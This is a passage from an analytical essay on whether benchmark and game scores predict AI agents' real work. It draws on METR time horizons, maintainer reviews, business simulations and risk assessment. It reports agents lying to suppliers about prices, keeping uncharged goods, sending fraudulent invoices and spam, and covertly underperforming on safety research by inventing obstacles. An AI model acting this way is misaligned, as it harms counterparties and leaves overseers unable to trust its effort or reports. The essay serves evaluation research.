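A simple model shows what this does to a correlation. Suppose a game score is the sum of general ability and skill specific to the game, and performance at work is the sum of the same general ability and skill specific to the job. If the three are independent and their variances across models are A, G and J, the correlation between the game score and performance at work is

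r = A / √((A + G)(A + J))

With A = 1 and G = J = 0.43, r is 0.7. If some companies then train heavily on the game and others don't, models will differ more in game-specific skill, which raises G. If G rises to 1.43, r falls to about 0.54, even though no model has become worse at the job.

If every company trained on the game equally, all the scores might rise by the same amount. The models' ranking would stay the same, but a forecaster relying on the earlier relationship between scores and performance at work would overestimate what every model could do. The overestimate would be smaller if the training also improved general ability, because performance at work would rise too.

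Epoch AI keeps its mystery game secret partly to prevent this kind of preparation. Another safeguard is to change a familiar game slightly. In *LMGAME-BENCH*, Sokoban training added 12.9 points on the board size used in training but only 3.1 on a larger board. Some of that difference is expected because the larger board is harder. But if one model's score falls far more than other models' scores when the board changes, practice at that particular game probably contributed a lot to its original score.

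## What changes when a person judges the work instead of an automatic check

In most of the correlations and training experiments, a program decided whether the work was good enough. METR has twice tested how much that matters by having people judge code that AI agents wrote. These two studies are the closest thing so far to a controlled test of the win condition, because the task, the model and the finished code stay the same and only the standard of success changes.

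### The same code under two standards

The larger study uses SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks that fell into the same cluster as chess puzzles. In each problem, an agent changes the code of a real open-source project to fix a reported fault, and a program then runs tests that the project's human developers wrote. The agent succeeds if every test passes. In a real project, the change would go to a maintainer, a developer who decides which changes the project accepts. Maintainers want the fault fixed, but they also have to look after the code for years, so they care whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions.

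In March 2026 METR had four active maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a change. They either accepted it or asked for revisions and gave the main reason.

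METR assumed that the maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failed changes covering 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected good work on only one problem. So when the tests are wrong, they usually pass work that the maintainers would reject.

Maintainers are inconsistent judges, so a raw acceptance rate would make the agents look worse than they are. METR measured the inconsistency by including 47 changes that human developers had written and the projects had really accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them, and METR used that figure as a baseline:

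normalised acceptance = share of AI changes accepted ÷ 0.68

If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's changes, its normalised acceptance is 34 ÷ 0.68 = 50 percent. The automatic scores don't need this adjustment, because all the human changes count as passing the tests.

On average, the automatic score was 34.9 percentage points above the raw acceptance rate and 24.2 points above the normalised one. These two gaps are enough to work out the averages behind them. If a is the automatic score and m is the raw acceptance rate, then

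a − m = 34.9

a − m/0.68 = 24.2

which makes m about 23 and a about 58. The agents passed the tests on about 58 percent of the problems, but the maintainers accepted about 23 percent, or 33 percent after normalisation. So even allowing for inconsistent judges, about four in ten of the changes that passed the tests weren't good enough. METR puts it at roughly half.

The size of the gap depends on a baseline from just 47 human-written changes. Sampling error alone could put the true baseline anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent, and METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55 percent and about 30 with one of 81 percent. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human-written changes, which would raise the baseline and exaggerate the gap. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

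The strictness of the maintainers' standard for accepting a change doesn't explain the gap either. METR also counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80 percent of the way to being acceptable, a standard that about 85 percent of the human changes met. The agents' scores were still only about half their scores on the automatic check.

### Why maintainers rejected code that passed

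Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the fault properly, and some broke other parts of the project. Better tests might have caught these failures. Other changes worked but were badly written. For example, some were long-winded or didn't follow the project's style. The tests didn't measure style, so an agent could get a perfect score while ignoring it.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on nearly the same number of the 95 problems (61 and 63), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

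A person's yes-or-no verdict can also obscure progress. Maintainers accepted hardly more of Claude Opus 4's changes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. But on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4 passed them and fell short only on code quality. This improvement is visible only in the maintainers' reasons for rejection.

METR had tried the same idea on a smaller scale in its August 2025 *Research Update*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. One task asked for a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji, and the human developer had written 26 tests for it. Overall, the agent passed the developers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and judged that none was ready for the project to accept, including the four that had passed every test.

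| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The last column has only four changes, so each one counts for 25 percentage points. Still, the changes that passed had nearly as many problems outside the main function as those that failed. In this small sample, the automatic score was a poor indicator of the quality of the rest of the work.

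Work that a reviewer rejects can still save time. METR estimated that when a change had passed the tests, a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring it up to standard, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task. These estimates are rough and didn't come from the developers.

The gap was wider in the pilot than in the later study, perhaps because the jobs were bigger. The human developers' changes averaged more than 500 lines in the pilot and about 17 in the later study, and a longer change gives a reviewer more to object to. But the pilot also used a single older model, counted missing tests as a fault and relied on METR's own reviewers, so the comparison doesn't prove that the gap grows with job size.

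METR doesn't claim that agents can't satisfy a maintainer. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review, and better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The March study also covered only one benchmark and one scaffold. Its newest model dates from September 2025, so the gap may differ for the leading models of late 2026.

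### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, also relies on automatic grading. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, normally 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long a human takes, and the model usually works much faster.

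METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses the geometric mean, which gives less weight to unusually slow attempts. A model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon, or the task length at which p is 50 percent, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of two hours and β = 1, the curve gives an 80 percent chance of success on a half-hour task, 67 percent on a one-hour task and 20 percent on an eight-hour task.

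Tasks that take people about the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

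METR makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to the agents and the people it hires, none of whom know the project beforehand. Automatic scoring keeps the measurement practical, because evaluating one model takes about 1,000 runs. Both choices make the tasks less like a normal job, where an employee already knows the code and the company's priorities. In a small trial by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix faults in METR's software. METR therefore compares a two-hour horizon to what a new employee or freelancer unfamiliar with the project could do in two hours.

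In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent, and to find it METR needs plenty of tasks of about that length, including some that the model fails. According to METR, the suite had only about 230 tasks and none longer than 30 hours. For many of the longest tasks, the human completion time was only an estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

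For a model this close to the limit of the suite, results on very easy tasks can distort the estimate. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve of success rate against task length. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and fell to 50 percent at a shorter task length.

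METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon, meaning the length of task that models can complete, is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

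### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues also examined how much it matters that their tasks are tidier than real work. They listed 16 "messiness" factors that tend to make real tasks harder and scored each task, except the very short ones, by how many of those factors it had.

| What the factors concern | Factors |
|---|---|
| How success is judged | Scoring is not fully automatic; the scoring rules are partly hidden; the result must also serve an unstated purpose; the agent gets no ready-made way to check its answer |
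| Mistakes and limits | A resource can run out; mistakes can be irreversible; starting again is difficult |
| Surroundings | Conditions change on their own; opponents exploit weak play; the agent must coordinate things in real time; it is hard to tell what caused an effect |
| Knowledge | The situation is unusual; the agent must seek out information |
| The agent itself | It must modify itself or its tools; it must improve itself permanently |
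| Origin | The task comes from real life, or represents it, without simplification |

The tasks averaged 3.2 messiness points, and none had more than 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After allowing for a task's length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. If that trend stayed linear, a task with 9 points would have a success rate about 47 percentage points lower than a task of the same length with average messiness, but the suite contained no tasks messy enough to check.

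The researchers then found that models did worse on the messier half of the tasks than on the tidier half, but improved at a similar rate on both. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in each half between January 2023 and May 2025.

This comparison is weaker evidence about win conditions than the maintainers' reviews. Only four of the 16 factors concern how success is judged, and a program could score every task in the suite, so even the messier half had a clear win condition. Closed games can also have several of the other factors. In Sokoban, a box pushed into the wrong corner can't be moved out again, and in xiangqi, the opposing program exploits weak play. Games can therefore be messier than METR's tasks in some respects. This may help explain why models that could complete long software tasks still failed at some games.

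Messiness that makes a task harder for people doesn't always make it harder for models. In one experiment, METR gave the files in a search task meaningless names and made the question vaguer. People took 53 minutes on average instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34 to 50 percent. The original question had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact name, failed to find it and guessed. The vaguer question led it to search more widely.

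### The dispute over the headline result

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's headline result should have been that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin's reason is that METR itself says messiness makes tasks more like real work.

The success rate on the messier half of the tasks is probably a better measure of how much real work an agent could do than the success rate on all the tasks. But it pools short and long tasks, and the messier ones also tended to be longer, so some of the low score is due to length. It may also overstate what an agent could do, because even the messier half was much tidier than a job like writing a research paper.

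Witkin also objects to METR's figures for how long people take on the tasks. METR recruited people mainly through its staff's contacts and got times from only about three successful attempts per task. It also paid by the hour, which rewards slow work, although it offered bonuses for speed. A common defence is that the trend is still right if all the times are too long by the same factor, but Witkin replies that the errors may not be uniform. If specialists would cut the times for long tasks proportionally more than for short ones, the real trend is less steep than the one in METR's graph.

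METR did not comment before Witkin's article appeared, but in a note for METR, Thomas Kwa accepts that the horizons are imprecise and that people often read too much into them. He also says that automatically graded tasks tend to overestimate real performance because developers can use any such task for training. To avoid this, he explains, METR would have to invent more realistic training tasks than the AI companies have.

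Kwa still defends the long-run trend. The tasks' lengths vary by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length should not change the doubling time much. For example, if the shortest times were right and the longest were ten times too long, progress across the whole range would amount to about 10 doublings instead of 13, and a doubling time of seven months would become about nine. The error matters more for estimates of recent progress, which depend on the long tasks. Kwa acknowledges a colleague's point that most of the long tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

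### Level and trend

Measured performance is clearly lower when a person judges the work. The best estimate comes from the March study, where normalised acceptance was about two-fifths below the automatic score. That gap can't be assumed to hold everywhere, because it depends on how demanding the judge is and probably on the kind of work.

Models did much worse on some tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task from METR's November update, in which models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But designing a good test is a different job from fixing code, so this result doesn't show how much of the drop came from having people judge the work and how much from the difficulty of the task.

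The gap is also very large for work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's internal data with METR-style horizons inferred from the models' general benchmark scores. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap could come from how each company times its tasks. If a company counts the hours its experienced employees take, its horizons would look much shorter than METR's, as the trial with contractors suggests.

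A forecaster can tolerate a large error in the estimated horizon if the trend is right. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the horizon on real work would lag the inferred one by about 18 months. If the gap keeps growing, the lag will be longer.

The March study doesn't establish whether the gap between automatic scores and maintainers' acceptance is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR included only models that held the record when they were released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the automatic scores.

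The gap in percentage points would also grow if the relationship between the two scores stayed the same. Automatic scores rose from about 32 to 66 percent in the roughly 15 months between the oldest and newest models in the study. If maintainers had accepted a constant 58 percent of the passing changes after normalisation, the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year. It widened by 9.6, so the study provides no evidence that passing the tests has become a worse guide to acceptance.

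AI might still improve more slowly on work judged by a person than on work checked automatically. One reason is that a program can supply training scores for passing tests much more easily than for writing clear code. METR's pilot report suggests that AI judges could narrow this gap if they gave useful scores on less tidy work. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied, although four months is a short period.

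Even if METR's time horizons double at a steady rate, that doesn't mean models are improving at a steady rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So the horizons have risen quickly, but they don't show how fast agents are improving at work that a person has to judge.

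## Long-running open-ended work and the assessment of risk

METR's time horizons come from tasks with a fixed end and, in most cases, an automatic score. Other researchers have given agents work that lasts for days, weeks or a simulated year and let them set many of their own priorities. These trials show more directly than any game what agents do when nobody tells them what to do next. Most of the trials still supply more structure than an ordinary job does, because the researchers need a way to compare results.

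### A simulated year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending machine business run by an agent, which must order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Each task is simple, but it is difficult to do them all consistently over a run of more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. Some agents misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, while others fell into "meltdown" loops of irrelevant activity, from which they rarely recovered.

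These breakdowns had no clear connection to when the model's context window filled up. This is some evidence against the idea that a lack of control appears mainly when work outgrows the window, although the models tested are now old.

Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation, has since made a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which the agent starts with $500 and runs the machine for a simulated year. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email and moves stock from a storeroom to the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

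By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance at the end of the simulated year, $15,515. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 (Andon Labs, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026) and cost about an eighth as much as Astra to run. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites a calculation by Andon Labs estimating that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance.

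Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422, about a third as much as Astra, although the two models scored the same on Artificial Analysis's measure of coding agents. Claude Opus 5.5 made less than the older Opus 5. If two demanding tests of agents can rank models this differently, a game score is unlikely to predict both.

Vending-Bench 2 is long, but it keeps all five supports that a game like the three-disc tower provides, except the short list of legal moves. The prompt states the goal and says that the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". The balance shows how well the agent is doing, the year has a fixed end, and nobody can dispute the final number. Andon Labs also made the scoring criteria clearer than in the first version and added tools for notes and reminders.

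A bank balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts, so a can of cola that had cost about $1.20 was reported as $0.95. In another run, its current supplier refused it a discount, but it told a new supplier that it was paying the discounted price, and the new supplier matched it. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context window or its reasoning shows that it invented the number, so the false price claims weren't lapses of memory.

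### Contracts with hidden costs

Mistakes in the vending business show up quickly. If the agent sets a price too high, sales fall the next day. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulates a business where the consequences take longer to appear. The agent runs a start-up for a year with $200,000 and a fixed staff. It chooses contracts, assigns employees to them and must cover a payroll that rises with every contract completed.

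About a third of the clients are dishonest. They offer attractive fees, but once the agent accepts, the work grows until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. Missing a deadline costs 35 percent of the advertised fee. The simulation never reveals which clients are dishonest, so the agent has to identify them from its own failures.

Suppose that every contract advertises the same fee, that honest ones always succeed and that dishonest ones always fail. An agent that accepts contracts at random, 32 percent of them from dishonest clients, earns on average

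0.68 − 0.32 × 0.35 = 0.57

of the advertised fee. An agent that avoids the dishonest clients earns the whole fee, and it saves the staff time that the others would have wasted.

Learning this is difficult because, at each turn, the agent sees only its last 20 turns and whatever it has written on a scratchpad. He et al. found that scratchpad use was the strongest predictor of success. Yet two-thirds of the runs contained no note about clients to avoid, and half of the 12 models accepted dishonest contracts more often than random choice would have.

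Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finishing with an average of $1.27 million, followed by the open model GLM-5 with $1.21 million. Seven models finished below their starting capital. Failure to spot dishonest clients accounted for 47 percent of bankruptcies. Other contracts failed because the agent gave them to employees with the wrong skills or took on too much at once.

With three runs per model, small differences in rank mean little, but some of these gaps are large, and they separate models with similar scores on standard benchmarks. Range restriction makes those benchmark scores least useful for comparing such models.

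YC-Bench also gives the agent plenty of structure. Each turn begins with a summary of the company's cash, payroll and active contracts, and simulated time stops while the agent thinks. But it does not remind the agent to review past failures and draw conclusions from them.

### Businesses with real customers

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a real business, a small shop in Anthropic's office. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), Claude could research suppliers, handle requests, set prices and manage stock, but the first phase lost money because mistakes and exploitable discounts added up. The second phase went better, but the shop also had a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles for agents, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model.

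Real customers can be more inventive than simulated ones. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that Wall Street Journal reporters talked another AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock. A larger AI-run store in San Francisco was losing money in September 2026. In Stockholm, Andon Labs gave an agent a lease, a budget and full authority over a café, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports good sales in the first two weeks. Publicity about the café's AI manager may have brought in some of the customers, so early sales are a poor measure of how well it managed.

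Bottleneck Labs, another company that tests agents, let the agent choose the business as well. In its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had any revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that providers blocked it, then billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. Most of the agents chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight.

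The newest trial of this kind is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, a bank account, a web host and the ability to create further agents. They could not sell by contacting strangers, had to deliver within 24 hours and had to offer something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. The businesses ran for 77 hours from 30 November 2026.

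| Model | Sales | Average result per business | Range across its five businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 | −$18 to −$254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 | −$95 to −$503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 | −$130 to −$311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. Astra won by the official measure, but an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. Astra spent little on advertising, declined to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and turned away paying customers. Fable made nearly all the sales, and its funeral-programme business had the highest revenue and the biggest loss of the 15.

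Three-day profit is as clear a measure as checkmate, but a buyer can learn very little from the ranking about which model could run a company. Measuring profit over three days rewards doing nothing, while measuring it over three years probably wouldn't. With five businesses per model, the $54 gap between Fable and Neon is also smaller than its standard error of about $83.

The trial does not show how far these agents are from human ability either, because no people started businesses under the same rules. Many sound businesses lose money in their first three days. The nearest thing to a human baseline is the typical business run by people, which turns about 4 percent of advertising clicks into purchases, compared with 1.7 percent for Fable.

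GPT-6 Astra ranked first in the simulated vending business two months before its successor failed to sell anything to real people. An important difference is that customers come to the machine in the simulation and the agent only has to serve them well, while in the real trial the successor had to decide what to sell and find buyers.

### Freelance projects and technical work

Freelance work lies between these extremes, because the client defines the project. The *Remote Labor Index*, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, contains 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video production. The agent gets the client's brief and files. People compare its work with what a professional delivered and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at the time produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects.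 Agents delivered incomplete work or damaged files, and often the quality was too low. That result is more than a year old, so it can't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

Agents do much better on long technical tasks that supply regular feedback. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks, from fixing large programs to legal work and games, that take a human expert 57 hours on average. An agent works on each for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests at any time, and it can submit work to a hidden judge, which returns a score or a diagnosis. Five models' average progress closely followed the curve

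S(t) = Sₘₐₓ / (1 + (tₘᵢ_d/t)^β)

where S(t) is the best score reached after t hours, Sₘₐₓ is the ceiling, tₘᵢ_d is the time needed to get halfway there and β is how sharply progress is concentrated around that time. If β is 1 and an agent gets halfway in three hours, it reaches 80 percent of its ceiling after 12 hours and 89 percent after 24.

The fit is very close for the average of all 134 tasks, and forecasts based on the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour runs well. Progress on individual tasks was much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. The curve is therefore useful for forecasting results across a large set of tasks, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular project will succeed. It also tracks the best result so far, so it never goes down, whereas a client receives whatever version the agent hands over at the end, even if an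 earlier one was better.

ByteDance Seed found that the speed at which agents learn during a task roughly doubled every three months across model generations. This is close to METR's estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months, though both figures come from tasks with a defined score.

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, lets agents work for weeks on rebuilding existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. Mantell and Stewart report that the best model scored 56 percent as of July 2026. Cotra points to similar feats from early 2026, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler, that would take people weeks or months. Those agents did better than their measured time horizons suggested. In each case the agent had a very clear target, because an existing program or a published standard already defines how the result should behave.

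| Trial | What the agent receives | What it has to decide | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode | A program to rebuild | How to design and write the copy | Percentage score |
| EdgeBench | A task and feedback from a hidden judge | Which approach to try and when to change it | Hidden tests or marking criteria |
| Vending-Bench 2 | One business, with customers and reminders | Suppliers, stock and prices | Balance after a year |
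| YC-Bench | Contracts, staff and a summary every turn | Which clients to trust and who does what | Funds after a year |
| Remote Labor Index | A brief and files | How to do the job and when it is good enough | Human judgement |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | $1,000, accounts and a few rules | What to sell, to whom and how | Profit |

Agents have completed technical jobs that would take people months but failed to make a profit in three days of running a business, so task length doesn't explain the results. They seem to do best when the task specifies the result in detail or returns frequent, reliable feedback. This fits the view that the clear goals and feedback of a game help agents, but the difference could also come from the subject of the tasks, since models have had far more training in programming than in selling.

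### Agents' failures and patients' errors

Some of these failures look like those of the patients who passed structured tests but could not manage everyday errands. In the first Vending-Bench, agents forgot orders they had placed, much as a patient forgets an intention when nothing around them prompts it. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to grow a phone app. It first made useful changes to the code, then spent most of the day repeatedly searching for a way to reach customers, like a patient who never moves on from the first of six tasks. The app gained five users and no new revenue.

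Astra's behaviour in the real businesses would probably count as an interpretation failure in the Multiple Errands Test. It read the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away an actor hired to play Santa, even though the actor was available within that time.

Broken rules are a much weaker parallel. When a patient breaks a rule in the shopping street, the observer counts an error and the patient's result gets worse. Opus 5.5 invented a price history to improve its result, and the scoring had no penalty for this. It calculated the false prices in its reasoning. The agent had kept the stated goal in mind and, if anything, pursued it too single-mindedly.

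Memory is another difference between the agents and the patients. If an agent in YC-Bench doesn't write down a dishonest client's name, it loses the information after 20 turns. Better notes could fix this, but the patients' problem remained even when their memory was good. The long sleeps are harder to classify. An agent waiting for replies may have nothing useful to do, but a 40-hour sleep takes up more than half of a 72-hour trial.

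Even if the agents' errors closely matched the patients', that wouldn't prove that agents have the same dissociation, since running a business may be harder than solving a tower puzzle. Project Vend's improvement doesn't settle this, because the shop got a better model at the same time as the extra support.

### The capabilities that matter for risk

Risk assessors care about open-ended work because the most serious scenarios would require it. METR, for instance, assesses whether the leading AI companies' models pose a significant near-term risk from loss of control. Its assessments draw on capability tests, real-world impacts, extrapolation and information from the companies, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

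Three capabilities matter greatly for such an assessment. An agent that could work alone for weeks could carry out a long harmful project without a person to correct it. An agent that could acquire money could pay for computers and services. Petersson presents Vending-Bench partly as a test of this ability, because many hypothetical dangerous scenarios depend on it. An agent that could do AI research could speed up the development of its own successors, leaving people less time to prepare for them.

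The business trials are imperfect evidence about the second capability because they mostly measure honest trade, while a dangerous agent might steal or cheat. Qwen's false invoices were an attempt at fraud, but Bottleneck Labs voided them immediately, so nobody knows how many recipients would have paid. The lack of revenue therefore doesn't show that such agents can't get money.

Average results can also be the wrong thing to measure. A company that uses an agent cares about its usual performance, but someone running many copies for a harmful purpose might need only one to succeed. If each copy independently has a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, however, which lowers this figure.

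Assessors also face unequal costs. If a planning benchmark makes a harmless model look dangerous, its developer may spend money on needless safeguards or delay a useful product. If the benchmark makes a dangerous model look harmless, the developer may release it without protection. Let C be the cost of unnecessary safeguards, L the loss from leaving a dangerous model without them, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. Safeguards that work are worth having when

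p > C / (C + L)

If the loss is 19 times the cost, the threshold is 5 percent.

Now suppose that 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and that 16 of those 20 and 24 of the 80 harmless models score high on a game. Of the 40 high scorers, 16 are dangerous, so a model with a high score has a 40 percent chance of being dangerous. Of the 60 low scorers, four are dangerous, so a low score reduces the chance from 20 percent to about 7 percent. The game is therefore informative, but 7 percent is still above the threshold, and the assessor should not drop the safeguards because of a low score.

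Results in some games have understated what AI could do. An assessor who took GPT-5.5's score on ARC-AGI-3, or the failure to learn Earthborne Rangers in July 2026, as a limit on AI's abilities would have been wrong then or soon afterwards.

For a company that plans to let an agent handle its accounts, by contrast, the worse mistake is to overestimate the agent's capability. False alarms can also harm safety if people stop responding to them. The right margin of error for a game score therefore depends on the decision the score will inform.

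### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed public assessment of the third capability, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing.

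They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR's staff guess that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Much of the estimate rests on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025 Anthropic's models had gained on it at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the 1.9 figure to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

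Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how well it applies to more complex work. AI research includes both well-specified tasks and more complex ones. An agent can make a training program run faster and measure the result within minutes, but there is no automatic score for deciding which experiment deserves a month of computing time. If models improve more slowly at such decisions, research as a whole may speed up less than the benchmarks suggest. But AI could still speed up research a great deal if those decisions take up only a small part of researchers' time, or if people can keep making them.

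Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions, and it says much of the redacted evidence can be interpreted in several ways.

The case also shows that estimates near a threshold can leave little room for error. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The ranges around all these estimates are too wide to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2.

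METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. This is sensible because acting too late is worse than acting too early, and a company that waits until it is certain may act too late.

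In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey about the use of models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. People's impressions of real work can also give false reassurance, so using them instead of a game score doesn't by itself make an assessment more reliable.

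### Ability and willingness

All of these tests can also give misleading results when a model doesn't try. People who play chess badly usually do so because they can't play better, and researchers tend to interpret an AI model's score the same way. But performance at work depends on both the model's ability and its willingness to do the task.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra's performance on matched coding tasks that were framed differently. OpenAI ran the comparison because staff had noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles when it helped with some safety research. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16 percent when it was framed as research to make models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

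Suppose Astra completed 16 percent of the items it tried and none of those on which it held back. It would then have held back on 37.5 percent of the safety items, because 16 × (1 − 0.375) = 10. This figure only indicates the rough scale, since Astra probably made a partial effort on many items.

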